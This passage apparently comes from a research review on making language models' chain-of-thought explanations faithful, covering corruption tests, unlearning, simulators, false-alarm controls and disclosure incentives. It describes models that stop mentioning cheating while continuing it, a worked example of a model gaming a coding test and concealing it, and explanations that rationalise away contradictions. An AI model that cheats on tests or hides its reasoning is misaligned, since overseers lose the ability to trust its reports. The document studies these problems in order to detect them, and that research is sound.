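Each model wrote 40 chains of thought per question, and the researchers scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or, using DPO, to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They did this separately with each of the four corruption tests and with the unlearning test, which they scored as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They used CC-SHAP, which compares attributions for the answer and the reasoning, only for evaluation because it takes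 about five minutes per response.

Training on the unlearning measure improved the other measures in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training on one corruption test improved another in only 45 and 51 of 72 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning measure is the more reliable training target.

The difference is smaller in a like-for-like comparison. The counts for unlearning include CC-SHAP, which improved about nine times out of ten regardless of the training target. The unlearning counts also exclude one run in which Llama did very badly on the logic questions, while the counts for the corruption tests include the equivalent runs. When all the runs are included and only the published scores on the four corruption tests are counted, unlearning improved 18 of 24 scores on each dataset, or 75%. The corresponding figures for training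 on a corruption test are 63% and 71%.

The gains themselves were small. The table shows the average change on the science questions.

| Trained on | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | +0.029 | −0.004 | +0.020 | −0.002 | +0.033 |
| Inserted mistakes | +0.023 | +0.036 | +0.013 | −0.019 | +0.010 |
| Filler tokens | +0.030 | +0.011 | +0.018 | −0.003 | +0.040 |
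| Paraphrasing | +0.023 | −0.005 | +0.020 | +0.009 | +0.021 |
| Unlearning | +0.022 | +0.003 | +0.020 | −0.019 | +0.048 |

A gain of 0.02 on early answering means cutting off the reasoning lowered the probability of the original answer by two percentage points more than before. A gain of 0.048 on unlearning means about one more step in twenty affected the answer. Training on filler tokens achieved 83% of that gain. This is useful because the filler-token test takes 0.04 seconds per response, while the unlearning test takes 20 minutes.

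Scores on the paraphrasing test often fell when other measures improved. After training on inserted mistakes, they fell in 8 of 12 cases across the two datasets. A model scores higher on the other three corruption tests if it changes its answer when its reasoning changes, but higher on paraphrasing if it keeps the same answer. A model that had simply become more likely to change its answer would therefore do better on those three tests and worse on paraphrasing.

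Another experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The researchers combined the parameter changes from two versions of Llama, one trained on early answering and one on filler tokens. The early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, and the score for inserted mistakes rose from 0.10 to 0.23. The paraphrasing score, which is ideally zero, worsened only from −0.02 to −0.04.

#### What the measures reward

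Sun and colleagues also read the Qwen2.5-7B chains of thought whose scores on the corruption tests had risen most, which came from 27 questions. For 15 of those questions, the score rose sharply on more than one test, usually because the reasoning now supported the answer better.

One of these questions asks which wheel would stop a car quickest. Before training, the model wrote that dry brake pads give the most friction, then chose wet ones. After training, it still chose wet pads but argued that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. A model can accurately report a bad reason, so the false physics does not make the explanation unfaithful. But the model had already chosen wet pads when its argument supported dry ones, so something else may have favoured that option. The new argument removes the contradiction that could have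 alerted a reader to this.

Other gains may have come from reordering the text. For a question about inherited fur colour, the model originally stated the key idea before comparing the options. After training, it compared the options first, and its early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was no longer settling on an answer and then justifying it. However, their test cuts off a third of the reasoning before the answer, so moving the decisive statement later could raise the score even if the model reached its answer in the same way.

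Eight of the largest gains appeared only on the test with inserted mistakes. In all eight, the model had dropped repetition, and the average length fell from 899 to 730 characters. A single altered word probably has more effect when the rest of the text doesn't repeat the same point.

The largest gains on unlearning were mostly on different questions. Some of the chains of thought for those questions used the fact supplied with the question more explicitly, while others barely changed. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have verified any of the measures, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning. They show how far the measures improve together, but, as with consensus training for attributions, agreement between measures doesn't prove them right.

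### Controls for misleading gains

A model can learn to say that a cue influenced it whenever it sees one, which raises the disclosure rate without making the explanations more informative. This habit can be detected from the false-alarm rate, which is how often the model reports being influenced by a cue that didn't affect its answer. The false-alarm rate revealed the habit in the model that Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained with verbalization fine-tuning.

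Hase and Potts compared their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, with verbalization fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b. Their method raised G-mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning, and had better recall and fewer false alarms. Its reward discourages false admissions because they can mislead the simulator, just as omissions can.

After the training by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B raised far more false alarms on MMLU questions than on Reddit stories, so researchers need to measure false alarms separately for each kind of cue.

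A longer explanation can score higher because it has more chances to mention the right cue. This is probably why reinforcement learning alone lengthened the reasoning in Hase and Potts's experiments. Comparing explanations of equal length, as Doi and colleagues did, shows whether an improvement depends on the extra text.

The effect of training on length varies with the training target. In Sun and colleagues' study, training on filler tokens lengthened Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on the logic questions from 284 to 324 tokens, while the other targets changed it by 13 tokens or fewer. Cheah and colleagues' reward made explanations shorter. Reporting length before and after training is therefore useful even when a measure does not obviously favor long answers.

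**More predictable answers.** A model's behaviour can become easier to predict while its explanations stay the same. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a very simple policy of refusing a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". A model that followed this policy and said so would be easy to predict, but it would refuse harmless questions about history and answer dangerous ones that used another word. Its explanation would be accurate, but a higher score than an earlier model's could reflect simpler behaviour rather than better explanation.

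A simulator given only the answer can show when a score rose because the model's answers became more predictable, since the simulator's predictions improve too. Hase and Potts used this check and found that more predictable answers accounted for two of their eight gains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes the comparison in its test, where the predictor makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it.

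Simulators can predict a model's outputs well without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as simulators to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's job from a biography. They chose examples on which each classifier was right half the time, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, which means they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually helped only slightly.

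Replacing the names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents the simulator from solving the task directly, but an explanation can still raise the score by revealing which name a label replaced. An "explanation" that only linked Class_0 to "surgeon" outscored every real method of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier made decisions. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline, along with more examples of the classifier's mistakes. Their simulators had no more than about 15 billion parameters and didn't write out reasoning, so more capable ones might make better use of explanations.

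Hase and Potts's design reduces both problems. They use generic questions, which prevents the simulator from succeeding by solving the question itself. Reasoning that merely repeats the model's answer gains no advantage, because the simulator that isn't given the reasoning also sees that answer.

Training could teach a model to use phrases that help one simulator but would confuse another reader. In Hase and Potts's main experiments, the simulator that supplied the reward also scored the trained model. They report gains with more than one simulator, which is evidence that the method works with different simulators. To test whether the explanations work for different readers, researchers need to score them with a simulator not used in training.

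The new simulator should be quite different from the old one. Three of the simulators that Poché and colleagues tried gave the same prediction about 85% of the time, so swapping one for another might reveal little. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of all three but worsened those of a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

Hsia and colleagues chose marked words by a vote among four approximate copies of the EVAL-X evaluator, then tested the words on the evaluator itself. With 100 words per review, the evaluator recovered the label 91% of the time. Explanations can therefore score well on a model they were not fitted to directly if they were fitted to approximate copies of it. People can provide a more independent test, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors.

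### Penalties for reasoning and rewards for disclosure

Penalising undesirable reasoning has led models to stop writing it while continuing the behaviour. Rewarding accurate disclosure creates a different incentive, so this result is not necessarily a reason to avoid training explanations altogether.

Suppose a model can pass a coding test only by cheating, and earns 10 points if it passes. One developer subtracts 4 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating. Another adds 4 points when the model accurately reports whether it cheated and subtracts 4 when it does not.

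| | Penalty for mentioning cheating | Reward for accurate disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and admits it | 6 | 14 |
| Cheats and leaves it out | 10 | 6 |
| Does not cheat and does not mention cheating | 0 | 4 |

The model scores highest by cheating in both cases, but it avoids the penalty by not mentioning the cheating and earns the reward for disclosure by admitting it. The developer who rewards disclosure gets a more accurate explanation but still has to stop the cheating by other means, such as fixing the coding test.

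A developer who penalizes a model for mentioning cheating can apply the penalty by reading the explanation, but can't tell from the text whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. A developer who trains the model to explain itself accurately needs independent evidence of whether it cheated. If the model may have used a cue, researchers can get this evidence by removing the cue and seeing whether the answer changes.

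Ferreira and colleagues use such evidence to penalise the behaviour. Because they add the admission themselves, the model can't avoid the penalty by leaving it out. They also tried this when choosing the best of 16 responses. The stricter version closed 41% of the gap between results with and without the cue for algebra problems, and 71% for pronouns. The version that added the admission after any change of answer closed only 9% and 32%, so the penalty's effect depends on how well the experiment detects the behaviour.

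If a developer rewards a model for disclosure but later penalises it for what it admits, the incentive to conceal could return. Ferreira and colleagues warn that further training without checks on faithfulness may undo earlier improvements. Developers can avoid this problem by using admissions to find and fix a flawed test, because the model's reward then doesn't depend on staying silent.

### Which failures the tests have caught

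The controls have worked best for disclosure of cues. Hase and Potts report high recall and a low false-alarm rate on SNLI, and a model that always or never admitted influence could not achieve both. Their tests on held-out cues also showed that reinforcement learning alone generalises less well.

In some tests, training did not raise the score. On generic variations of MMLU questions, Hase and Potts's training slightly lowered the accuracy of both simulators, with and without the reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that a model can easily learn to raise a simulator's accuracy on any kind of question.

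It is less clear whether better disclosure makes a model depend more on its written reasoning. Sun and colleagues left tests with hints out of their six measures because the results depend on how a judge identifies an admission. Their experiments therefore don't show whether training a model to report a professor's influence would also improve its results on the corruption tests, or whether training on those tests would make it report that influence more often.

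Stronger training could also expose weaknesses that these experiments did not. Sun and colleagues trained on responses the original model had already written, because most of their measures were too slow for reinforcement learning. A model that kept generating new responses during training would have more chances to exploit a flawed measure. Hase and Potts did not combine their method with training for correct answers, so it is unknown whether their models would keep disclosing cues if later training rewarded answers that concealed them.

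The controls also do little to detect explanations that name the right cause but describe its effect wrongly. Cheah and colleagues' reward gave full marks to the explanation that contained "tutorially", even though that explanation contradicted the model's own answer. A lower false-alarm rate or a fixed length would not have exposed the error. A simulator might have exposed it, if the contradiction led the simulator to predict the wrong answer to the question without that word.
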